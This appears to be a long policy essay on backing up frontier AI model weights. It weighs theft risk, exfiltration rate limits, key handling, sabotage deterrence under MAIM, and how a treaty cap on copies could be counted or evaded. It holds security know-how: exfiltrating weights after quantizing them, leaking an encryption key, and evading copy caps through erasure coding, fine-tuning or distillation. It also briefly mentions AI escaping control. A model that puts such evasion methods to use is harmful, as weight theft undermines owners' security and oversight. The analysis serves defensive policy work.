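Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the encrypted drives in a year and, independently, a 5% chance of stealing the key. The chance of getting both is 0.5%. With five such backups at separate sites under the same key, the chance of getting the key and at least one backup is about 2%, compared with a 41% chance of getting at least one of five unencrypted copies. But the two thefts are independent only if the owner stores the key away from the drives and has different people handle each, because an employee with access to both could steal both.

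A thief can also take the drives first and wait years for the key. The owner can re-encrypt the remaining backups with a new key, but the old key will still open the stolen drives. This risk matters less as the model ages and better ones replace it.

Keys can leak in ways that weights can't. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, such as changes in its power use, that reveal something about the data inside. According to RAND, many experts think these signals leak data too slowly to expose a whole set of weights, but they can reveal a key. RAND is also particularly concerned about people with "break glass" access, who can open everything in an emergency. Recovery from a backup is such an emergency, so somebody needs this access.

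The owner faces the same tradeoff with keys as with copies. Every spare key protects against losing the only one in a strike, but gives a thief another target. RAND's SL5 forbids any system for recovering lost keys. This is the safest rule against theft, but it makes the loss of a key permanent. Splitting the key among several holders can ease the problem.

### When copies differ

If each site has its own theft risk, the chance of at least one theft becomes

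1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Suppose a company serves a model from 20 datacentres, each with a 2% chance of theft in a year. Its total risk is about 33%. An offline backup with a 0.5% risk raises the total by only a third of a percentage point, but a neglected backup with a 10% risk would raise it to 40%. Closing a few serving sites would reduce the company's risk far more than giving up a well-guarded backup.

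The vault doesn't add much protection against missiles either, since some of the 20 replicas would probably survive. It is more useful against sabotage that spreads through the company's network and corrupts every replica.

If a developer uses a model only for research and keeps it at one site with a 2% risk of theft, the well-guarded backup raises the total risk to about 2.5%, and the neglected one raises it to nearly 12%. How well the owner guards the backup matters much more when there are few copies.

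Extra copies add less to the risk of theft when their sites share a weakness, because the copies can be stolen together and a thief who already has the weights gains nothing by stealing them again. Suppose each site's risk is still 10%, but half of that comes from a shared flaw that would expose every copy at once. The chance of losing at least one of five copies is then 28%, rather than the 41% it would be if the risks were independent. Shared weaknesses also make extra copies less useful for survival, since a single failure can destroy them all. An owner who separates the copies to prevent this may be giving a thief more independent chances, unless the separate sites are also better protected.

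The added risk also depends on the thief's resources. The formula fits a state that can attack every site at once. A thief with only one team would probably pick the weakest site, so an extra copy guarded at least as well as that site would add little risk. If the sites have broadly similar protection, the 41% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

### How fast weights can leave

A thief who gets into a datacentre still has to get the weights out. At 10 gigabits a second, a 2.1 TB file takes about half an hour to transfer, which may be too short for anyone to notice. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that files of this size are harder to smuggle out than ideas or algorithms, which a person can memorise. Slower outbound connections make the transfer take longer, leaving more time to detect it.

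| Outbound speed | 2.1 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 525 GB (4 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 47 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days |
| 27 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to at most 5% of the size of the weights to leave a protected site in a year. For this model that is 105 GB a year, or about 27 kilobits a second. The hardware enforces the limit, for example through cables that can't carry more, so it works even if nobody detects the theft. The SL5 draft relies on the same idea.

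The limit has to be stricter than it first appears, as the right-hand column shows. A thief can round the weights to 4 bits before sending them and still have a fairly good model. In a mixture of experts like Mistral's Large 4, part of the file might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's actual size. At 27 kilobits a second, a tenth of this file could be stolen in two years, so a cautious owner would cut the limit to about 2.7 kilobits a second.

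Even the looser limit lets out only about 550 words of plain text a second, which may be enough for a research team but not for a public service with thousands of simultaneous users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them highly useful and practical, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The SL5 draft is mainly for developers that use their best models for in-house research, where the results are far smaller than the weights.

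Offline backups get around the limit altogether, because someone can carry a drive holding the whole training checkpoint out of the building in a bag. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, which makes it harder for one employee to copy them to an extra drive.

A thief who steals an encrypted backup drive stored outside the datacentre does not need to get the weights out through the slow connection. If the key is still in the datacentre, an intruder there has to send out only 256 bits, which takes about a hundredth of a second at 27 kilobits a second. Staff can prevent this by moving the key elsewhere and erasing it from the datacentre as soon as they have written and checked the backup.

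## Whether backups weaken deterrence by sabotage

The argument that backups weaken deterrence is that sabotage deters by threatening to destroy something hard to replace, and a backup makes the weights easy to replace. A state with a backup would therefore have less to fear from sabotage and be freer to race for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows naturally from their advice against fortifying datacentres.

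The second step is true only of files. A frontier project also needs chips, which a backup of the weights does not replace. How much a backup weakens the threat of sabotage therefore depends on what the rival would attack.

### Four kinds of attack

Sabotage can defeat a bid for dominance if it delays the leading state longer than its lead, because the rival then has time to catch up. The delays in this table are illustrative and assume, as before, that retraining takes four months, restoring a backup takes three days and replacing chips takes a year. In the third row, a saboteur starts feeding bad data into a four-month training run halfway through, and the engineers notice only at the end.

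| Attack | Delay without a backup | Delay with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder deletes the weights but leaves the chips intact | 4 months | 3 days |
| A strike destroys the chips and the weights | 16 months | 12.1 months |
| A saboteur corrupts a training run | 4 months | 2 months |
| A spy copies the weights | None | None |

The argument that backups weaken deterrence is strongest when the sabotage is deletion. A state with a three-month lead would lose it if its weights were deleted, but with a backup it could be working again within a week. But the intruder also has to delete every serving replica, so deletion works much better against a secret research model at one site than against a public model running in 20 datacentres.

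A backup would change the outcome of a strike on the chips only if the United States' lead over China were between 12 and 16 months. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney estimated that lead at about six months in 2025. With a lead of that size, the strike succeeds with or without a backup.

Spare chips change this result. If the state can regain enough chips in one month, the strike delays it by five months without a backup and by 1.1 months with one, so a backup would preserve a three-month lead. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more American datacentres, partly to provide redundancy. Under MAIM, a rival would have more reason to worry about those datacentres than about the backups, although backups and spare datacentres make each other more useful.

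Corruption falls in between. With dated checkpoints, the engineers go back to the halfway point and lose two months, so a state with a three-month lead stays ahead. If they can't tell which checkpoints are clean, they may have to start again despite the backup.

Such savings can weaken deterrence, as the earlier formula for denial shows. With a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10, sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time against a state without backups, and a backup undoes three in ten of those successes. The success rate drops to 66.5%, and the state is better off trying. But if the rival also threatens a punishment of 50 whenever sabotage succeeds, a rate just over 60% is enough, and the threat still deters. MIRI's essay points out that cautious leaders may also hold back when the average result favours trying, because a high chance of losing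 a huge investment frightens them.

### Theft as a maiming attack

A backup does not remedy theft, because the owner still has the weights, but theft can still defeat a bid for dominance. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, a state fears its rival's lead more than its rival's absolute level of technology. Stealing the leader's best model can cut a six-month lead to almost nothing if the thief's country has the chips to run it. The gap opens again when the leader finishes its next model, so the thief has to keep stealing.

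Backups therefore affect deterrence in two opposite ways. They protect the owner against deletion but give the rival more copies to steal. In the earlier example, a second full copy raised the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 19%. A rival that expects to steal the model has less reason to bomb the datacentre.

An encrypted drive in a well-guarded vault makes deletion pointless and is very hard to steal in usable form. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it no longer hoped to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models. If they are right, the backups that security specialists recommend are also the ones most likely to alarm a rival.

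States still have reason to guard their backups well, because terrorists and criminals could steal them too, and a second state with a dangerous model might lose control of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the difficulty of making security good enough to stop thieves who don't work for a state while leaving states able to sabotage each other. In RAND's terms, that means stopping the criminal groups of SL3 but not the most capable state hackers of SL5. This is hard because both groups use many of the same methods and differ mainly in skill and money. Developers who reach SL5 will have security too strong for states to sabotage each other.

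### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues took the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as a precedent for limiting protection. ABM systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads, could save millions of lives, so many people found it strange that governments would agree to do without them. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed limits at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin objected that defensive weapons were not the problem.

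The case for limits is that a missile defence too weak to stop an all-out attack could still make a surprise attack tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If the other side attacks first with all of its warheads, 900 get through, so the defence is nearly worthless. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the enemy's warheads, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors might stop them all. The side without interceptors would respond by building more missiles, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Both governments eventually accepted that they would be safer, and spend less, if their cities stayed exposed.

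Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned missile defences covering a whole country and allowed each side two protected areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, then shut the site in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

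In December 2001, George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. He wanted protection against a small number of missiles from terrorists or hostile states other than Russia. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

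The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until one party decided it needed protection from somebody outside the agreement. A copy cap would face that pressure from the start, because owners of AI models already need protection from fires, criminals and their own mistakes. A state could also abandon a copy cap much faster. After withdrawing from the treaty, the United States took about two years to install its first interceptors in Alaska, which gave Russia time to respond, whereas a state could copy a 2.1 TB file in half an hour.

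### Whether a backup is more like an interceptor or a submarine

Missile submarines also survive an attack, but most strategists think they make nuclear war less likely. An enemy that can't find them can't hope to escape retaliation, and their owner doesn't have to rush to fire before losing them. Unlike interceptors, which protect the targets, submarines protect the means of retaliation. The ABM Treaty allowed for this difference by letting each side defend a field of missile silos, and it didn't stop either side from reinforcing its silos.

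A backup drive can resemble the submarine, the interceptor or both, depending on what the state does with the model. If a state uses a finished model to defend its power grid against hackers, the backup is more like the submarine because it preserves that defence after an attack. An offline copy of the latest checkpoint is more like the interceptor if the state is training a model to dominate its rivals, because the copy lets training continue despite their sabotage.

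The submarine comparison is also inexact because a state rarely needs its own frontier model to retaliate. Missiles, human agents and ordinary hackers can still damage the attacker's datacentres. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes a similar point, seeing no general reason why sabotage of one side's project would stop that side from sabotaging the other's. The comparison would be more accurate if a state's hackers came to depend on a single model, since losing it would then partly disarm them.

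Hendrycks and Khoja think the nuclear standoff is a poor test of MAIM, and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. In these terms, a backup is like a hidden stock of enriched uranium. After the strikes of June 2025, inspectors could not account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which made it hard to judge how far the attack had set the programme back. Uranium still needs centrifuges or a weapons workshop before it becomes a bomb, just as weights need chips, so a hidden stock shortens the rebuilding but does not remove the need for it.

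### The case for staying vulnerable

The case for MAIM rests on a factual claim and a recommendation. The factual claim is that states can cripple each other's largest AI projects today because those projects need huge concentrations of chips. The recommendation is that states should preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes, for example if training needs less concentrated computing power or developers become harder to spy on. States might agree to keep their chips in a few central places and disclose how many they have. They could also impose some limits without an agreement, for instance by threatening to cripple any project that tries to build a large underground datacentre.

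A threat of war would not work well against backups. A large underground datacentre takes years to build and leaves traces that satellites can photograph, such as spoil heaps and power lines, but an engineer can make a backup in an afternoon with equipment that every datacentre already has. A rival would probably learn of the backup too late, if at all, and few governments would believe a threat of war over an ordinary precaution.

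Backups also weaken two reasons Hendrycks and Khoja give for thinking MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. The cost of backups would hardly slow such a state's research, because a few encrypted drives cost almost nothing compared with a datacentre. Other hardening might reveal hostile intent, but a backup would not, because every careful company keeps one.

Other parts of their case are unaffected. They see early sabotage partly as a warning to the racing state that its rival is alarmed and willing to go further, and a state that restores its files after a cyberattack has still received that warning. They also want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, so the threat doesn't have to defeat every project forever. And they say critics blame MAIM for dangers that would come with any race to superintelligence. Hidden backups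 are one example, since a rival would worry about them even if no one had proposed MAIM.

### The case for resilience

Other strategists draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM turns the logic of nuclear deterrence upside down. Peace held, in his view, because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and MAIM would make the threat of striking first a permanent policy. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

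- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and act with visible restraint.
- The United States gathers as much intelligence as it can on AI progress in China and elsewhere, and on the risks of misuse and loss of control.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- Society becomes more resilient to attacks and accidents of all kinds.

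The fourth part matters most to Mazarr. It includes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI system, actively defending them, and adding redundancy. He does not mention copies of weights, but a backup fits the list easily.

Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. He expects many small advances, strong in some fields and weak in others, and years of work before discoveries become useful products or weapons. Rivals would then have no need to stop a project at the last moment, so it would matter little if backups made that harder. But if AI research suddenly began to speed itself up, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, backups would protect the state that was about to dominate everyone else. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who believe in a sudden jump might act on that belief even if it is false.

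His plan also has an internal tension, because it calls for the United States to hide parts of its AI system while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each country would be hiding what the other was trying to find out. A backup might satisfy both aims if its existence were known but its vault were secret, though it would satisfy neither if the rival discovered it by accident.

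Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar view through different reasoning. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely to mean AI at least as good as humans across a fairly wide range of tasks. To avoid a disaster on the way to advanced AI, they want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They do not offer a plan for winning the AI race or slowing it down.

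The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it without having to respond at once. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller compared the 1950s, when both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack, with the later 1960s, when their arsenals were much harder to destroy. By the later period, leaders had more options and crises had become less intense. Frelinger added that the system could better tolerate mistakes because nobody had to make an all-or-nothing decision immediately.

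The same reasoning favours some backups. A government that could lose its only copy may rush to use the model, or start an automated research programme before its rival can interfere. With a secure backup, it can wait. But the Cold War arsenals became able to survive an attack on both sides at roughly the same time, and for most of the 1960s neither side expected the other's next weapon to end the contest. If only one state can restore its model, the other may still rush.

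### If sabotage only causes delay

Some critics of MAIM think sabotage is too weak to deter, with or without backups. MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The state can't take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The rival can monitor the red line.
3. The rival can communicate it clearly.
4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. It is also believably willing to.
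6. The threatened harm is greater than the likely gain.
7. The state being threatened responds to costs and benefits.

Backups mainly affect the fourth and sixth conditions, by making sabotage less likely to succeed and less damaging when it does. The essay's main objection concerns the first three, and it raises two problems that banning backups would not address. First, AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Second, a rival could demand inspections, but it would have to threaten sabotage to get them, and the threat depends on knowing what the inspections would reveal.

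The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which teams play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. The writer had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. The games are a limited sample, and they are better evidence of what the players expected than of what real attacks would do. If the players were right, sabotage causes delays too short to deter anyone, and a ban on backups would lengthen those delays.

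The essay recommends drawing the red lines much earlier, around chip factories or the gathering of chips in large datacentres. Backups would matter less under this system, because it would stop a dangerous model from being built rather than try to destroy its files afterwards.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would believe a threat of sabotage. An attacker would have to risk war for an uncertain result, since the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. Moving a training run requires a backup, because the run can continue at another site only if a checkpoint survives outside the first. Wildeford and Delaney also note that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which might deter China from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja instead use the same kind of American warning to argue that MAIM doesn't need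 exact red lines, since the warning has no precise trigger and no rival has seemed keen to test it.

The two readings are compatible. Vague threats can deter, and a vague American threat may deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. The commenter calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and regards it as plausible but destabilising. Such a threat would protect a datacentre far better than a backup could, because the rival would never attack.

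### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), uses game theory to model the AI race between the United States and China. Its first model is a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other.

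The payoffs below illustrate how this happens and what backups might change, though Root's own payoffs may differ. Suppose each state starts with 3. A state that sabotages its rival loses 1 from carrying out the attack and gains 2 from setting the rival back, while the victim loses 3. Then suppose both states have backups that undo two-thirds of the damage, which also removes two-thirds of the attacker's gain.

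| Choices | State's payoff without backups | State's payoff with backups |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 3 | 3 |
| Only the state sabotages | 4 | 2.7 |
| Only the rival sabotages | 0 | 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | 1.7 |

Without backups, each state does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival chooses. Both end up with a payoff of 1, when they could have had 3 by holding back. In this game, once backups undo more than half the damage, a state loses more than it gains from sabotage, so both do better by holding back.

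This result depends on low stakes. Root's later models add "wonder weapons" that one side might gain from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is a little surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. If stopping a rival from getting a wonder weapon is worth 10 rather than 2, a backup that removes two-thirds of the gain still leaves 3.3 for a cost of 1, so sabotage is worthwhile again. Backups would then reduce everyday sabotage, but states would still be tempted to attack a project that looked close to success. When Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, he finds conditions under which the two states might cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

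*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a starting point and argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. If so, states race out of fear rather than for gain, and a backup's effect on the rival's beliefs could matter more than how much damage it undoes.

Deterrence also depends on how close AGI seems. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states that repeatedly choose whether to keep to an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI seems closer, less time remains to punish a cheat, and the threat of detection deters less. If the punishment is sabotage, a backup weakens it further by shortening the delay it causes. A month spent recovering matters little ten years before AGI, but could decide the outcome in the final year.

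### Pressure to strike early and widely

A rival that learns of a planned backup may decide to attack before it is complete. Suppose the rival rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the cost of attacking at 20. An attack on the weights works nine times in ten before the backup exists and four times in ten afterwards. Let r be the rival's estimate of the chance that the state intends to race. If the rival attacks now, it pays 20 for certain, and if the state was racing there is still a one in ten chance that the attack fails. Its expected cost is

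20 + 10r

If it waits, it attacks only if the state turns out to be racing, but the attack then fails six times in ten. Its expected cost is

r(20 + 60) = 80r

Attacking now has the smaller expected loss once r exceeds about 29%. If no backup were coming, the expected loss from waiting would be only 30r, which is never more than the 20 + 10r from attacking, so the rival would have no reason to hurry. The numbers are invented, but the same temptation has long led states to start preventive wars when they expect to be in a worse position later.

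This danger should be small for routine backups. Developers copy their files from the first days of a project, long before a rival would think of attacking, so there is no obvious moment to strike. A sensible rival would assume copies exist. The risk is greater when a state changes its habits in a crisis, for example by flying drives to a vault it has never used. A state that wants a protected copy would do better to make it early and refresh it on a regular schedule.

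A rival may also respond to backups by attacking more sites. If each attack has an 80% chance of destroying a site, one attack has the same chance of destroying a single copy. With copies at three sites, one attack on each has only a 51% chance of destroying them all. Attacking each site twice raises that to about 88%, but takes six attacks instead of one. More attacks kill more people and are harder to pass off as a limited warning, particularly if some sites are in cities.

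A state without chips can't do much with its backup, so a rival could ignore the vaults and attack the chips. In the simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing power, even one round meant hitting several dozen targets. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, adding a few vaults to the target list would hardly make the task larger.

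A more serious effect may be that backups make small attacks rarer and the remaining ones more destructive. Backups are most effective against file deletion and the corruption of training runs, which are among the less violent options on MAIM's ladder of escalation. They do little against strikes on chips. A rival that expects its hackers to fail may therefore skip hacking and go straight to missiles.

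### Backups in a third country

To destroy a copy stored in another country, a rival must attack a state that may have no part in the dispute. Estonia and Luxembourg, for example, both belong to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. A missile fired at an Estonian vault in Luxembourg could bring the whole alliance into the war. That risk makes the vault safer, but if the rival attacks anyway, a dispute between two states becomes a much larger conflict.

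Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain show that a foreign location does not guarantee safety. Both countries were hosting an American company's machines while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran. A host that accepts a rival power's weights takes on a similar risk, and may not know whether the drives hold an old model or the latest checkpoint of a project that others consider a threat.

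The rival could also act more quietly, by bribing the vault's staff or pressing the host country to delay the return of the drives. The host controls the roads and the electricity, so it could make a backup useless for weeks without entering the vault. A small host country that trades heavily with the rival might give in. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping another copy at home, but then gains less from the foreign one.

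The host's chips matter as much as its alliances. If the host has a large datacentre, the project could resume there within days, and the rival would have reason to treat that datacentre as part of the project. The rival could then target the AI industry of an ally that had only agreed to store a few drives.

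## What a limit on copies would have to count

A limit on copies of a model requires a definition of a copy. No published proposal appears to set a maximum number of copies of a model's weights, so the designs below are inferred from related plans, and their numbers are illustrative. The closest proposal is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which suggests confining a model's weights to a small number of physical locations, such as the datacentre that trained it and perhaps a few others. This is meant to let inspectors monitor everything the model does, which they can do only if they know every place that runs it. The paper also calls for very strong security at those sites, which would make sabotage harder.

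Other proposals set limits earlier, on training and chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Chips are much easier to count than files, because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them.

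### Six possible limits

The table compares six forms of copy cap for a state that trains its newest model in one datacentre.

| Limit | Recovery it leaves | Theft risk it removes | Vulnerability it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies in total | Good, unless an attack destroys both | The risk from every further copy | Moderate |
| Copies at named sites only | Good after accidents, poor after a planned attack | Stray and forgotten copies | High against missiles |
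| No copies abroad | Good in a large country, poor in a tiny one | Foreign hosts and long journeys | Low in a large country |
| Offline backups only | Good, but slower and slightly out of date | Theft of backups over a network | Low, especially against hackers |
| No training checkpoints kept elsewhere | Finished models only | Little | High until training ends |
| Six-month wait before the first backup | Older models only, until the wait ends | Extra copies of the newest model | High for six months |

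A limit on the total number of copies is the simplest to write down. By the earlier figures, a state with two copies has an 84% chance of keeping at least one through an attack and a 19% yearly risk of theft, compared with 99% and 41% for a state with five. But nobody could apply the limit literally, because storage systems automatically duplicate files in case a disk fails, and a state would exceed a cap of two while still training the model. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, points out that ordinary training already spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves numerous checkpoints (Barnett 2026, in *The Closing Window*).

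Counting sites avoids this problem, because everything in one building counts once. It also fits the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which confines each weight enclave to a single facility. The drawback for the owner is that declaring sites shows attackers where to strike. If declaring three sites raises the chance that an attack destroys each one from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance that at least one copy survives falls from 94% to 49%. Supporters of MAIM might welcome that, but terrorists could also use the list if it leaked.

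A ban on storing copies abroad would keep third countries out of the conflict. The United States and China would lose little, since each can put vaults thousands of kilometres apart within its own borders, but Monaco would lose nearly all its protection against a local disaster. The ban would also make it harder for allies to share AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership that would jointly train a frontier model and might then transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country.

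A rule allowing only offline backups would push states towards the kind that best protects against cyber sabotage. To keep states exposed to hackers, a treaty would have to require every backup to stay connected to a network. Few governments would agree to that, because it would make the weights much easier to steal.

A complete ban on training checkpoints is impractical, because chips fail during every long run. A treaty could instead forbid checkpoints from leaving the datacentre and require staff to delete them after a few days. A strike three months into a four-month run would then set the run back three months rather than about a week. Of the six limits, this one comes closest to restricting the "interceptor" kind of backup, which lets a bid for dominance continue despite sabotage.

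The ban would also have to cover weights saved during training without the rest of the checkpoint, because a state that kept only the weights could resume training with little delay. It would have to rebuild the optimiser's two running averages, but with β₂ at 0.999, a common setting, the slower one mostly reflects the last few thousand steps, and a long run may have hundreds of thousands.

A six-month waiting period would leave the newest model exposed while it matters most, since Wildeford and Delaney put the United States' lead over China at about six months in 2025. The wait would do little harm in peacetime. If a datacentre has a 2% chance of burning down in a year and retraining takes four months, the risk over six months is about 1% and the expected loss is about a day. But a rival would know when the wait ends and might attack in the fifth month for fear of losing its chance. Developers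 could also shorten the wait by presenting a new model as an update of an old one.

### The American export rule of 2025

The United States briefly had a rule on where copies of some models could go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It covered closed weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published, if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. If someone published a more capable open model, the threshold could rise to the number of operations needed to match that model.

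Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from those countries could use an exception to store weights elsewhere, though not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The exception set conditions on storage. A site had to meet the federal government's security requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside auditor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions.

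The rule set no limit on the number of copies, so a company could have kept a hundred in approved buildings. It may have encouraged backups, because it required companies to rate both the confidentiality and the availability of weights as "high". The federal standard behind the rule requires systems with that rating to have backups at a separate site. BIS wanted to keep the models away from rivals, and it had no reason to leave American companies exposed to sabotage.

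In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with the main requirements of the AI Diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Earlier controls on advanced chips stayed in force, as did general restrictions on exports to sanctioned countries and certain military users, but there was no enforced licence requirement specifically for closed weights. BIS also promised a replacement without giving a date, so a developer planning a vault abroad has to watch for new licensing rules.

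### Files that are almost copies

A cap that counted only complete, identical files would be easy to evade. A state could cut the file into pieces and store them at different sites. With erasure coding, a standard storage technique, it could make ten pieces, any three of which are enough to rebuild the file. For Mistral's Large 4 at 16 bits, each piece would take up 0.7 TB and all ten would take up 7 TB, as much as three and a third full copies.

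| Storage | Chance that the model survives an attack | Chance that a thief gets the whole file in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete copies at three sites | 94% | 27% |
| Ten pieces at ten sites, any three of which rebuild the file | 99% | 7% |

The table uses the same risks as before, 0.4 for destruction and 0.1 for theft at each site. The ten pieces do better on both measures, but under a rule that counts complete files, they would count as no copies. A workable rule would have to count how many sites, across all of them, an attacker must destroy before nobody can rebuild the model. The 7% risk of theft applies only if a single piece is useless to a thief. A third of a mixture-of-experts model might be valuable on its own, so the owner would need to encrypt the pieces.

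Compressing the weights can get around a limit based on storage space. An allowance of 2.1 TB fits one copy of Large 4 at 16 bits or four copies at 4 bits, and the 4-bit copies would still work fairly well. The Diffusion Rule addressed part of this problem by controlling versions with rounded weights like the originals, for models produced abroad with American chips.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, changes many of a model's weights, so the new file has a different checksum. A developer may keep dozens of fine-tuned variants for different tasks, and after a disaster most of them could replace the original. Counting by family would be safer, with one allowance shared by every model that descends from the same original training run.

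A cap on copies needs a rule for when a descendant counts as a new model. The Diffusion Rule counted later training towards its 10²⁶-operation threshold, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). It also let approved datacentre operators fine-tune a covered model outside the listed countries, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations used for the original training. If a copy cap treated any descendant past 25% as a new model, a developer could evade it by training a variant slightly past that limit and claiming a new allowance. Counting all descendants under the original model's cap would prevent this, but a company that builds each generation on the last would then have to fit its whole product line under one cap.

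Smaller models trained on the original's answers are the hardest to classify. This method, called distillation, can pass on much of a large model's skill in a particular field. The smaller model may share no weights with the original, so comparing files would not reveal the connection. If the cap ignores distilled models, a state can keep one as a partial backup. If the cap includes them, inspectors have to test each one and judge how much of the original's ability it has.

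A large archive of the original model's answers is a kind of backup too, because engineers could train a new model on it. So are the original training data and code, though using them means repeating the whole training run. A limit on copies of the weights can therefore slow recovery but not prevent it.

### Models that already run in many places

In practice, a cap would also have to exempt serving replicas, the copies of the weights held in memory to run the model for users. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on groups of at least 64 chips, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls for frontier AI. A company using 64,000 chips in groups of 64 would have 1,000 complete sets of weights in memory, so a total cap of two or three copies would shut down the service.

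With that exemption, the cap has very little effect on a popular model. If a company serves the model from 20 datacentres, each with a 0.4 risk of destruction, the chance of losing every replica is about one in 90 million, so banning the backup in the vault would not help a rival that planned to use missiles.

An offline backup would help a little more against hackers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that sabotage spreads through the company's network and wipes every replica. If the offline backup had a separate 40% chance of being destroyed, it would cut the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 4%.

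A backup cap therefore matters mainly for models that a developer uses internally and runs at one or two sites, where a single backup makes the weights much more likely to survive. Supporters of MAIM also worry most about these models, since an "intelligence recursion" could take place entirely inside a company. Barnett notes that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without another large training run.

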